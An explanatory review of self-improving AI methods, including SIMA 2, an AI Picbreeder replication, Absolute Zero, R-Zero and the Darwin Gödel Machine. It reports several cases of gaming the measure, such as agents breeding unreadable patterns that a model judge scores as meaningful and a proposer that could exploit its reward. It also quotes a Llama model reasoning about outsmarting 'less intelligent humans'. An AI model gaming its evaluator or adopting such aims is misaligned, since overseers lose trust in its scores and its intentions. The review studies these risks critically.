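OMNI-EPIC and DiCode can check success with code because they have access to the simulator's internal state. Commercial video games usually don't expose their internal state, and the physical world has no such state to read. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays from screen images using a virtual keyboard and mouse, so unlike Voyager, it can't read its surroundings as text.

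SIMA 2 is a small Gemini model trained further on gameplay, most of it supplied by people. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards, while others worked in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Contractors also suggested tasks for a later stage of reinforcement learning. Without this training, the same Gemini model succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the training environments and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, so what they had learned about games from text and images evidently wasn't enough to play them well.

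The self-improvement loop starts after this training and needs no new human demonstrations. One Gemini model looks at the game and generates an instruction that SIMA 2 should be able to carry out from its current position. Another scores a recording of SIMA 2's attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so. A score of 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts, so the improvement is stored in its weights.

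The first test was in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the team had left out of SIMA 2's training. To measure improvement separately from the choice of tasks, the researchers used a fixed list, including gathering berries, putting out a campfire and going to sleep in a shelter. Over successive rounds of training, SIMA 2's scores rose above 50 on the whole list, coming close to the scores for recordings of human players and sometimes exceeding them.

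This is good evidence that an agent can learn from its own practice with a model as the judge. The experiment didn't test choosing tasks, because the list was fixed. SIMA 2 was also trained to increase the same kind of Gemini rating used to measure its progress, so some of the gain could reflect behaviour that Gemini rates highly rather than real improvement at the tasks. The researchers reduced that risk, but didn't remove it, by adjusting the scoring instructions until the ratings agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings.

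The team reports that SIMA 2 also learned new skills in the full version of the loop, in which Gemini sets the tasks as well. The team describes this as learning "from scratch", although SIMA 2 had already trained on human play in other games, several of which involve the same kinds of gathering, crafting and building. People also wrote the task setter's instructions. The team can change these to push the agent towards skills it lacks, so the team still controls what counts as a useful task.

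In another set of experiments, DeepMind's Genie 3 model generated the world as well. It turns a written description or an image into an interactive scene and responds to the keyboard and mouse in real time. SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research simulators, but it could find its way to particular places in Genie 3's photorealistic landscapes and cities. The team presents these results as examples and gives no success rates. It also reports that SIMA 2 improved itself in Genie 3's worlds.

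A generator like this could remove the limit that a fixed simulator places on OMNI-EPIC and DiCode. But a simulator's code can keep a closed door closed, whereas Genie 3 has to keep its world consistent from one image to the next. When DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025, it said a world could support a few minutes of continuous interaction. That is long enough to walk to a landmark but too short for a long chain of crafting, in which a tool made early has to be there later. There is also no reliable record of the world, like Voyager's inventory, to check a success against. If Genie 3 draws an object wrongly and Gemini misreads the recording, nothing in the loop would reveal the error.

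### Picbreeder with the people removed

In all these systems, people told the model what kind of thing to look for. Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, had no goal. Visitors picked one or more pictures they liked from an abstract set and got a new set of random variations on them. They repeated this as often as they wanted and could then publish the result for others to continue from. A small neural network produced each picture by calculating a colour for every point. Visitors started with shapeless pictures and arrived at faces, insects, skulls and cars that nobody had set out to make. The surviving record contains 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry.

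*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), by researchers from Sakana AI, MIT and New York University, describes a reconstruction of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which accept both images and text, replace the human visitors. The paper compares the results with the original site's record. An agent, normally Gemini 2.5 Pro, sees 100 pictures from the shared archive and picks one to continue from, or starts afresh. It makes selections for 20 generations, slightly fewer than the average for human visitors, then publishes a picture and gives it a title. Other copies of the model rate the published pictures from 1 to 5. The researchers had wanted the agents to decide when to publish, but the agents published almost immediately and stopped, so the researchers made the 20 generations compulsory.

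The researchers used four measures. Semantic recall measures how closely the best-matching picture in the archive fits each of 1,824 names of ordinary things, as scored by a separate model. The paper describes this measure as a sum of distances but treats higher values as better, so the published numbers appear to be average similarities. Visual coverage measures how widely the pictures differ in appearance, and semantic coverage does the same for one-sentence captions written by Gemini. Tree balance measures how evenly the family tree branches, and it is low when most pictures descend from a few favourites. The values for the models are averages of six runs with 2,000 published pictures each.

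| Who or what made the choices | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Gemini, seeing one earlier step | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Same, with 25% random selection steps | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Gemini, seeing no earlier steps | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
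| Gemini, seeing ten earlier steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Gemini, seeing the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Gemini with 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Gemini with 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| Gemini with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

In the standard setting, Gemini produced recognisable things almost as well as people did and far better than chance, but its archive was no more varied than one produced by chance. The archive contained dozens of near-copies of a few shapes, especially ones resembling foxes and fishbones, and its low tree balance shows that agents kept returning to the same ancestors. People also seemed to make larger leaps. The published ancestors of one human-made car run from a face to an eye to a frog, while a car made by the agents came from an abstract bird by way of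 a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. This is a single pair of examples, but it fits the other measures.

### Adding noise, memory and personalities

Replacing a quarter of the agents' selection steps with random ones made the archive more varied without making the pictures less recognisable, which counts against the quality of the model's choices. More randomness than that made the pictures less recognisable. The family trees hardly changed, so the pictures looked more varied but still descended from the same few that the agents favoured.

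Agents that saw none of their earlier steps published many duplicates, and showing them one earlier step prevented much of this. With ten earlier steps, variety fell below chance, and several runs filled up with nearly photorealistic soda cans seen from above. The researchers suspect that when an agent can read its earlier explanations, it sticks more closely to the aim it has already stated. Variety recovered when agents saw the whole session, but the prompt in that condition also asked them to explain what was new about their picture, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the longer memory from that of the request.

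Another Gemini model wrote the personalities as short descriptions. With only ten personalities, each agent tended to keep to its own part of the archive. One that liked terracotta red published a long series of nearly identical red squares. With 1,000 personalities, an agent rarely found pictures of its own kind to continue from, so it built on other agents' pictures. The runs with 1,000 personalities had the highest semantic coverage, slightly above that of people. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) lists this among its encouraging results and reports that some varied populations approached or matched the human archive.

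That match is doubtful. In the runs with many personalities, 10% to 20% of the pictures were dense, unreadable patterns. These patterns were almost absent from the other runs and had the highest semantic coverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the captions used for the measure and also played the visitors. The researchers compare the patterns with adversarial images, which look meaningless to people but which a model recognizes as something. The agents may have been breeding pictures that Gemini describes as meaningful but people find meaningless, which would be another case of a search exploiting its measure. The higher tree balance isn't clearly an advantage either, since random selection scores highest on it. Visual coverage, which doesn't depend on Gemini's captions, stayed below the human level.

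### What this says about a model's taste

The replication doesn't refute OMNI's idea that models have absorbed human judgments of what is interesting. OMNI's judge only had to recognise that collecting seven pieces of wood adds little to collecting six. Picbreeder's agents had to make thousands of choices in a row, each of which changed what they could choose from next. A slight preference for foxes does no harm in a single judgment, but over many generations it can fill an archive with foxes. The agents could recognise and refine a promising shape, but they were poor at leaving it for something else, an ability that novelty search was meant to supply.

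The comparison also disadvantaged the model in some ways. The original site probably had thousands of users with different tastes, while the standard experiment used copies of one model that weren't given different personalities. Each session began with a fresh copy, so having chosen foxes in earlier sessions couldn't lead an agent to choose something else. The standard prompt didn't ask for novelty, whereas OMNI-EPIC retrieves similar earlier tasks and explicitly asks whether a new one adds anything. This might prevent some of the repetition, but OMNI-EPIC's diversity results compare it only with reduced versions of itself, over a few hundred tasks at most. Comparing it with a human record like Picbreeder's would be a stronger test.

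A more capable model might also do better, though the evidence is mixed. The smaller models tended to produce visual noise, and two open-weight Qwen models produced almost nothing else. Larger models also wrote better curricula in DiCode. But Gemini 3 Pro did worse at Picbreeder than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it focused even more narrowly on refining the same few pictures.

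## Absolute Zero: language models that write their own training problems

Absolute Zero, a method from Tsinghua University and two other institutions, trains a language model on problems that the model writes itself. It relies on computer programs, which can be checked by running them, whereas Picbreeder's agents couldn't be wrong about a picture because nothing checked their choices. Absolute Zero trains the same model both to choose problems and to solve them, so the improvement is in that model's own weights. The model that chose the tasks in Voyager and OMNI-EPIC kept the same weights throughout.

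*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds on a common way of improving a model's reasoning. The model attempts many problems, a program compares its answers with the known ones, and reinforcement learning makes successful reasoning more likely. People don't have to write out the reasoning, but they still have to collect the problems and answers. Zhao and colleagues expect this collecting to become a bottleneck as models improve, so they removed the need for it.

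### Three kinds of problem from one program

Every problem consists of a Python program, an input and the resulting output, with one part hidden. For example, if the program subtracts the smallest number in a list from the largest, the input [3, 9, 4] gives the output 6.

- Deduction: the solver sees the program and the input [3, 9, 4] and has to predict 6.
- Abduction: the solver sees the program and the output 6 and has to find an input that produces it. The list [0, 6] is also correct, because the check runs the program on the solver's answer and compares only the outputs.
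- Induction: the solver sees a short description and a few pairs, such as [3, 9, 4] with 6 and [5, 5] with 0, and has to write the program. The check includes pairs the solver hasn't seen, so a program that just lists the known cases fails.

Training repeats four steps.

1. As proposer, the model sees some of its earlier problems and writes a different one, consisting of a program and an input. For induction, it takes an existing program and adds new inputs and a description.
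2. Python runs the program, and its output becomes the correct answer. The system rejects programs that crash, return nothing, use certain packages that could damage the computer, or give different outputs on two runs.
3. As solver, the same model attempts the problem several times. Python checks each answer, and the success rate determines the proposer's reward.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model for both roles. Every valid problem joins an archive, whether or not it earned a reward.

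The archive began with a single program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it.

In one abduction problem from training, the program calculates the running totals of a list, looks for two that differ by a target number, and returns the earlier one. The solver had to find a list and a target that would make the program return 1. It tried [1, 2] with a target of 1, but the running totals, 1 and 3, differ by 2. After several more failures it tried [2, −1, 1], whose running totals are 2, 1 and 2. The last two differ by 1 and the earlier is 1, so the answer was correct, although the proposer had used a different input.

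### Results against human-written problems

Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and tested them on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems. The models had not trained on any of these problems. The table compares them with models trained by reinforcement learning on human-written problems. The overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages.

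| Starting model and training | Human-written problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | none | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| with Absolute Zero | none | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| with SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| with Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, no further training | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
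| with Absolute Zero | none | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| with AceCoder-Rule | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| with PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The paper's main claim is that Absolute Zero outperformed every model trained on human-written problems, with an overall score of 50.4 against 48.6 for the best of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero. But the 50.4 came from a version that started from Qwen's coding model, while Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general one. Absolute Zero scored only 46.8 when it started from the general model too. The coding version beat the other models that started from the coding model, though PRIME-Zero scored well above it in mathematics. At this size, then, a model's own problems can roughly replace several thousand human-written ones, which is impressive even if they aren't better. The starting models had already learned from a great deal of human text and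 code, so "zero data" applies only to the last stage of training.

The researchers also tested the general model with parts of the method removed. Its overall score fell from 46.8 to 43.8 without past problems in the proposer's prompt, and to 43.3 with deduction problems alone. When they trained only the solver and prompted the proposer without training it, the score fell by just 1.4 points, to 45.4. Learning to choose problems, the part of the method closest to self-direction, therefore added little to what the model could already do when prompted.

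People had also made most of the choices, including Python, the three kinds of problem and the formula for scoring a problem's value. The model could write any program that met these conditions, including ones that manipulate text or calculate the area of a triangle, but it couldn't drop the task of predicting what programs do if that stopped being useful.

Zhao and colleagues also noticed worrying passages in the reasoning of a Llama model trained this way. In one, the model describes an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The team gives several examples but no rate, so it is unclear whether self-play made such passages more common. Zhao and colleagues recommend human oversight of this kind of training.

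### Two rewards for the proposer

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) drops the code executor. It trains one copy of a model to write problems, mostly in mathematics, and another copy to solve them. Because no program can run a problem written in ordinary language, it treats the solver's most frequent answer as correct.

If $p$ is the solver's success rate, Absolute Zero gives the proposer

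$$r = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if } 0 < p < 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1.\end{cases}$$

R-Zero's reward uses $s$, the share of the solver's attempts that agree with its most common answer. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, gives it as

$$r = 1 - 2\,\bigl|s - \tfrac12\bigr| .$$

Two other papers write it as the smaller of $s$ and $1-s$, which is half as large but ranks problems in the same order. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for problems worded like others in the same batch.

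The table shows the rewards for a solver that makes eight attempts. The R-Zero rewards are based on the temporary assumption that the share of attempts that agree equals the success rate.

| Correct attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Absolute Zero favours the hardest problems that the solver can still solve. Its reward equals regret on a solvable task and is zero if every attempt fails. R-Zero favours problems that the solver gets right on half its attempts, as the learnability score does. Both formulas discourage impossible and trivial problems, but Absolute Zero's reward is highest when only one attempt in eight succeeds, and that success may be luck. A proposer could exploit this by writing tedious programs whose output the solver occasionally guesses.

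### When the majority is wrong

Attempts can agree on a wrong answer, which affects the first row most. Suppose one attempt in eight is correct and four of the other seven give the same wrong answer. Then $s$ is one half, and R-Zero gives the proposer the full reward of 1. The problem also passes the filter for the solver's training set, which keeps problems with agreement between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. The wrong answer becomes the label, and training rewards the solver for repeating it. More attempts will probably agree on it next time, so the solver will start to appear to have mastered the problem.

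Absolute Zero checks a model's predictions by running the code in Python, so a wrong answer earns nothing even if the model gives it every time. If the model predicts 5 for the list [3, 9, 4] in every attempt, Python still returns 6.

In R-Zero, the problem grows as the proposer writes harder questions, because a majority vote is least reliable on those. VentureBeat reports that 79% of the majority answers were correct in the first round and that the proportion then fell. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this kind of failure a self-confirming loop. It ranks the ways of checking an answer from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, running code, trained judges, and a model's agreement with itself. In the survey's reading of the literature, self-improvement has been strongest where the check was most reliable, though it presents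 this as a pattern rather than a measured law.

An executor's correct labels keep false answers out of training, but the training can still become unstable. The survey describes experiments by Jianzhe Lin in which models trained on code with a real pass-or-fail test improved and then collapsed, sometimes to a success rate near zero.

### An early plateau

Most of R-Zero's improvement comes in the first round of training. According to the *R-Zero* project page, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 averaged 42.6 on mathematics before training and 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 after one, two and three rounds, so the first round produced 84% of the gain. An average that includes three tests of general reasoning rose from 27.1 to 34.3 in the first round and 34.9 in the second, then fell to 34.6 in the third. The page describes the improvement as progressive, which is true of the mathematics scores,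 but the later gains are small. The 8-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern.

Longer runs are less encouraging. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that R-Zero's scores usually levelled off or declined after three rounds, moving back towards those of the untrained model. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, trained models for five rounds, with three runs of each. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on six mathematics tests rose only from 38.9 to 39.4. The smaller model improved from 30.1 to 38.3, so models don't always return to their starting scores. Dineen and colleagues used the proposer's stated answer as the label instead of the majority vote, so their results aren't an exact replication.

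### Problems that only look different

The two teams blame the plateau mainly on diversity collapse, in which the proposer keeps writing the same few kinds of problem. Dineen and colleagues found that nearly all of the collapse happened between the first and second rounds. Over that period, the average of a figure they call "difficulty" rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger one. They compare this figure with the filter's upper limit of 0.7 on solver accuracy, so it appears to measure agreement among the solver's answers. If so, most new problems had become too easy to be useful.

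Measures that compare wording did not detect the change, but measures of the number of distinct question types and the amount of learnable information in the questions stopped rising early. R-Zero's repetition penalty also compares wording, and only within a batch, so the proposer can avoid it by rephrasing an old problem or returning to it in a later round.

Li and colleagues call this the diversity illusion. One of their examples pairs a problem about chickens and rabbits with one about cars and wheels. Suppose a farm has ten chickens and rabbits with 28 legs in total, and the solver must say how many are rabbits. If the problem instead asks how many cars there are among ten motorcycles and cars with 28 wheels, almost all the words change, but the equations and the answer, four, stay the same. In R-Zero, the penalty for repetition kept falling while Li and colleagues' own measures of repetition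 rose, both within and between rounds.

Dineen and colleagues suggest that the rules of a game link difficulty to skill in a way that language doesn't. A Go player can create a difficult position only by playing well, and must improve to remain a challenging opponent. A proposer working in ordinary language can find a template that reliably makes the solver give inconsistent answers, without understanding why the question is hard. The curriculum then contains confusing questions instead of instructive ones, and R-Zero's reward can't distinguish between them.

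### Remedies from 2026

Dineen and colleagues propose vocabulary dropout, which limits the words the proposer can use. A language model builds text from a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. For each batch of problems, the method bans a random 15% or 25% of this vocabulary, except the symbols needed for formatting. The proposer can't settle on one template because it keeps losing access to some of the words that template needs.

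R-Diverse lowers the proposer's reward when a new problem resembles problems from earlier rounds. Before the comparison, a separate coding model translates each problem into a program with neutral variable names, so the chicken problem and the car problem produce nearly identical programs. Old problems also make up 30% of the solver's training set.

The table gives average mathematics scores. The two teams used different sets of tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

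| Remedy and starting model | Rounds | R-Zero | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary dropout, Qwen3-4B | 5 | 38.3 | 39.3 |
| Vocabulary dropout, Qwen3-8B | 5 | 39.4 | 43.8 |
| R-Diverse, Qwen3-4B | 3 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| R-Diverse, Qwen3-4B | 5 (R-Zero: 3) | 49.1 | 52.6 |
| R-Diverse, Qwen3-8B | 3 | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, Qwen3-8B | 5 (R-Zero: 3) | 54.7 | 56.5 |

The largest gain, 4.4 points, comes from the better of two dropout settings, and that setting lowered the smaller model's score to 36.5. Much of that gain also comes from small competition tests with noisy results; on one, the standard error for ordinary R-Zero was 7.7 points. R-Diverse provides more useful evidence about the plateau, because its scores kept rising between the third and fifth rounds. Varied problems evidently postpone the plateau, though five rounds is a short test for a process meant to continue indefinitely.

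Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, spreads the curriculum over a map of mathematics. His method, Prism, sorts about 12,500 human-written problems into 128 regions by similarity of meaning and counts how often the proposer has visited each one. The proposer's reward is

$$r = g(p)\,\bigl(1 + 5\,e^{-n_c/\bar n}\bigr),$$

where $g(p)$ is a difficulty score that peaks when 75% of the solver's answers agree, $n_c$ is the recent number of visits to the problem's region, and $\bar n$ is the average over all regions. A problem in an unvisited region earns 6 times its difficulty score, compared with 2.8 times in a region with an average number of visits. An impossible or trivial problem still earns nothing, however unusual it is. Prism scored best on six of seven tests and beat R-Zero by 4.0 points on problems from the AMC competitions and by 3.7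 on Minerva Math. As Mishra acknowledges, the method is no longer free of human data, because people's problems determine where the regions are.

Other methods bring in outside material more directly. SPICE, which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the model write questions from retrieved documents. The questions are then limited by the range of the documents, which is much wider than the range of topics the proposer tends to produce on its own. R-Few, the method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), shows the proposer a few human-labelled problems and trains the solver on a mixture of human and synthetic ones. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it scored 3.0 points higher than R-Zero. This gain is comparable to those from the diversity methods, which suggests that a little human guidance helps about as much as an elaborate penalty for repetition.

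Vocabulary dropout, R-Diverse and Prism change which problems the solver sees, but a model still decides which answers are correct. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a study by Sophia Xiao Pu and colleagues, self-play survives only if the system controls what enters the training set and ties the reward to something real, and it normally collapses when either condition fails. The three methods leave the second condition unmet, which helps explain why these remedies for R-Zero delay the trouble, since making the problems more varied doesn't correct wrong labels.

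### From problems to tools

Researchers have extended the loop from models that give single answers to agents that use tools. Agent0 (Peng Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts without external data and trains one agent to set tasks and another to carry them out with tools. Tool-R0 (Emre Can Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play to teach agents to use tools.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) does something similar for agents that search for information. A proposer writes questions and their answers, and a solver learns to find the answers. Some questions require several linked searches. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, which pushes it toward questions that need more searches. Search results come from outside the model, which gives the loop some of the grounding that R-Zero lacks, although a retrieved page can be wrong or ambiguous in ways that a program's output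 can't.

Tools also complicate the choice of problems, because a question can divide the solver's answers even if no tool would help with it. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* makes this objection to R-Zero's formula, which measures how divided the answers are but not whether a problem would teach the solver to use its tools better. Learnability scores have a broader form of this limitation, since they don't measure whether a skill is worth having.

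Some projects have turned to tasks without a single correct answer. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver, and *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing. Such methods rely on the weaker kinds of check in Chen and colleagues' ranking, so they are the most prone to self-confirmation. Their tasks are also the closest to those a self-directed agent would face, since few goals outside mathematics and programming can be checked by running code.

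### New ability or old ability made reliable?

All the scores above measure how often a single attempt succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in twenty attempts before training and nineteen times in twenty afterwards, its score on that problem rises from 5% to 95%, even though it could already solve it. Training has made an existing ability reliable, which is valuable in practice but doesn't show that a model can keep teaching itself new things.

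Several results suggest that much of the improvement is of this kind. Absolute Zero raised the coding model's mathematics average by 15.2 points without training on any of the usual mathematics problems. Practice with programs may have taught the model to work more carefully, but it must already have had most of the mathematical knowledge. The gains also depended on the starting model. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall, while a Llama model gained only 3.2. This pattern is consistent with stronger models having more ability to bring out, though they may also learn faster.

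The case is stronger for R-Zero, because its labels come from the solver. A majority vote can teach a model to give its most common answer more consistently, but on a given problem it can't supply a correct answer that the model rarely or never finds. R-Zero's quick rise and early plateau fit this explanation. Dineen and colleagues also cite studies in which reinforcement learning reduced the variety of a model's solutions and may have failed to produce ways of reasoning that the starting model lacked. The survey describes another method, LaTRO, that improves reasoning without external reward by using the probabilities the model assigns to its own text.

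However, an executor gives the model new information when Python's output differs from a confident prediction, and enough such corrections could teach the model to do something it couldn't do before. On tests resembling their training problems, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 training steps, when the smallest had levelled off. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned without human games, which shows that self-play can create ability where the rules are reliable. R-Diverse shows that a poor curriculum caused part of R-Zero's plateau, so the plateau doesn't prove that the model had nothing left to learn.

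The evidence so far suggests that these loops mostly bring out abilities the models gained in pretraining, and it is stronger for R-Zero than for Absolute Zero. Training would clearly have added ability if the trained model regularly solved problems that its starting version fails to solve in thousands of attempts.

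## The Darwin Gödel Machine: coding agents that rewrite themselves

Unlike Absolute Zero and R-Zero, which change only a model's weights, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the weights of its language models fixed and lets a coding agent rewrite its own harness. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. Rewriting it is a coding task, so a better coding agent should also be better at making the next change to itself.

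### From proof to trial

The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design introduced in 2003 by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also proposed the early curiosity rewards. A Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, a formal statement of the goal. Its code includes a proof searcher. As Schmidhuber explains in *2006* (2007), the searcher works systematically through pairs of proofs and programs until it finds a program that rewrites the machine and a proof that the rewrite will increase utility. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may alter any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

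According to *Gödel Machines*, such a rewrite can't trap the machine in a local optimum the way crouching trapped POET's walker. Before changing anything, the machine has to prove that changing now is better than continuing to search for another rewrite. But this guarantee covers only what the machine can prove, and hardly any useful change to a present-day agent can be proved better in advance. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool that suits one setup and confuses the agent in another. Nobody can work out the tool's effect from the code alone, because it depends on how the language model responds.

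The team, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI, therefore replaced the proof with a coding benchmark. A benchmark score is much weaker evidence than a proof, because it is noisy and a change that raises it may still lead to a dead end. The team added an archive of earlier agents so that the search could return to one of them after reaching a dead end. Gödel Agent, a 2024 system, could already rewrite its own code but had no such archive.

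### One generation

The first agent is a small Python program built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has one tool that runs shell commands and another that can only show or overwrite a whole file. Each generation has five steps.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is its benchmark score and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that scores 40% and has no children has a weight of 0.27, slightly more than the 0.25 of an agent that scores 50% and has one child. A childless agent at 20% has a weight of only 0.05, but no agent's chance falls to zero unless its score is perfect.

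2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a failure. It reads the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, and the hidden tests for that task. Its instructions ask for one improvement that would help on any project, written up like a request to a software engineer.

3. The parent receives this request together with its own code and makes the change.

4. The resulting child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, the harder of two benchmarks, a child that solves over 40% of these and ranks among the best two agents so far gets another 140.

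5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children met this condition.

### Scores, cost and transfer

SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects. The team used a subset, SWE-bench Verified, that people had checked for solvability. Over 80 generations, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The whole-benchmark figure is the better estimate, because the agent that scores highest of many on 50 tasks is partly selected for luck. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

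These scores are now out of date. Much stronger models have replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) rates the benchmark as flawed. An OpenAI audit had found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it examined reject correct solutions. The difference between the first and last agents' scores is more informative than either score alone, since both agents used the same model and took the same tests.

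The final agent could view part of a file and replace an exact piece of text. It summarised conversations that grew too long and rejected patches that changed only test files. It also wrote up to three candidate solutions, tested them and picked the best. Some of the gain therefore came from doing more work on each task, and the researchers confirm that the better agents cost more to run.

OpenHands, an agent that people had designed around the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. The search had started from a deliberately crude agent and roughly matched what human engineers could already get out of the model. That is an achievement for an automatic process, but a smaller one than the jump from 20% to 50% suggests.

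The improvements partly carried over when Zhang and colleagues changed the model or the benchmark. The table compares the first agent with an evolved one after these changes.

| Evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
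| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | not stated | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | not stated | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The researchers conclude that the improvements generalise across models, and the SWE-bench agent's clearly do. But the Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, gained barely a point when it ran on either Claude model, so its changes may mostly have compensated for o3-mini's weaknesses. The improvements transferred better between programming languages. An agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in the other languages as one evolved on all of them.

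### What the archive and self-modification added

Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with parts of the method removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always continues from the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

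The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it always continues from its latest agent, even if the last change made that agent worse. Few engineers would do this, so the version that always picks the best agent is a fairer comparison. It scored about ten points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and eight points lower on Polyglot, which is stronger evidence for keeping weaker agents available.

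The third row shows the results without self-modification. An unimproved agent makes every change, so an agent's improvements don't help it edit its own code. This version still achieved about three fifths of the full gain on both benchmarks. Most of the progress therefore came from ordinary trial and selection, and self-modification added the rest. Even that contribution is uncertain, because the version without self-modification cost about $10,000 to run on SWE-bench, less than half as much as the complete system, and the SWE-bench figures appear to come from one run of each version. On Polyglot, three runs of the complete system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the difference there is less likely to be due to luck.

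### A weak ancestor

The final SWE-bench agent descends from the first through six changes. Two of its ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that always continued from the best agent would probably not have built on either.

The published code gives some idea of what the first of these weak agents contributed. Agent 24, which scored 40.5% and had many successful descendants, introduced the third change in the line, the tool that replaces an exact piece of text. It inherited the first two changes, the check that rejects useless patches and the ability to view part of a file, and the new tool's code builds on the second. If the agents are numbered in order of creation, the weak agent from iteration 4 introduced one of those two inherited changes.

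However, the drop at iteration 4 may have been noise. On 60 tasks, a score near 20% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so an agent can score below its parent by chance. The archive would still help in that case by keeping the agent available as a parent, but it would be compensating for a noisy test rather than preserving an agent that was actually worse.

Agent 6 had tried the same improvement as agent 24, finer control over edits. It kept the old editing command, added modes for changing single lines or words, and scored only 23.3%. Agent 24 probably scored higher partly because of what it had inherited, but the two attempts show why the search benefits from trying one idea several times.

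### What people still decided

The agents could change any part of their own harness, and o1 chose which improvement to try next. People decided nearly everything else, including the benchmark, the rule for selecting parents and the instructions for o1, and the agents could not change any of these. The language models' weights stayed fixed, so the improvement was all in the archive of agent programs. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but left this for later because of the computing it would take. The search ended after 80 generations, so it is unknown how much more the agents would have improved.

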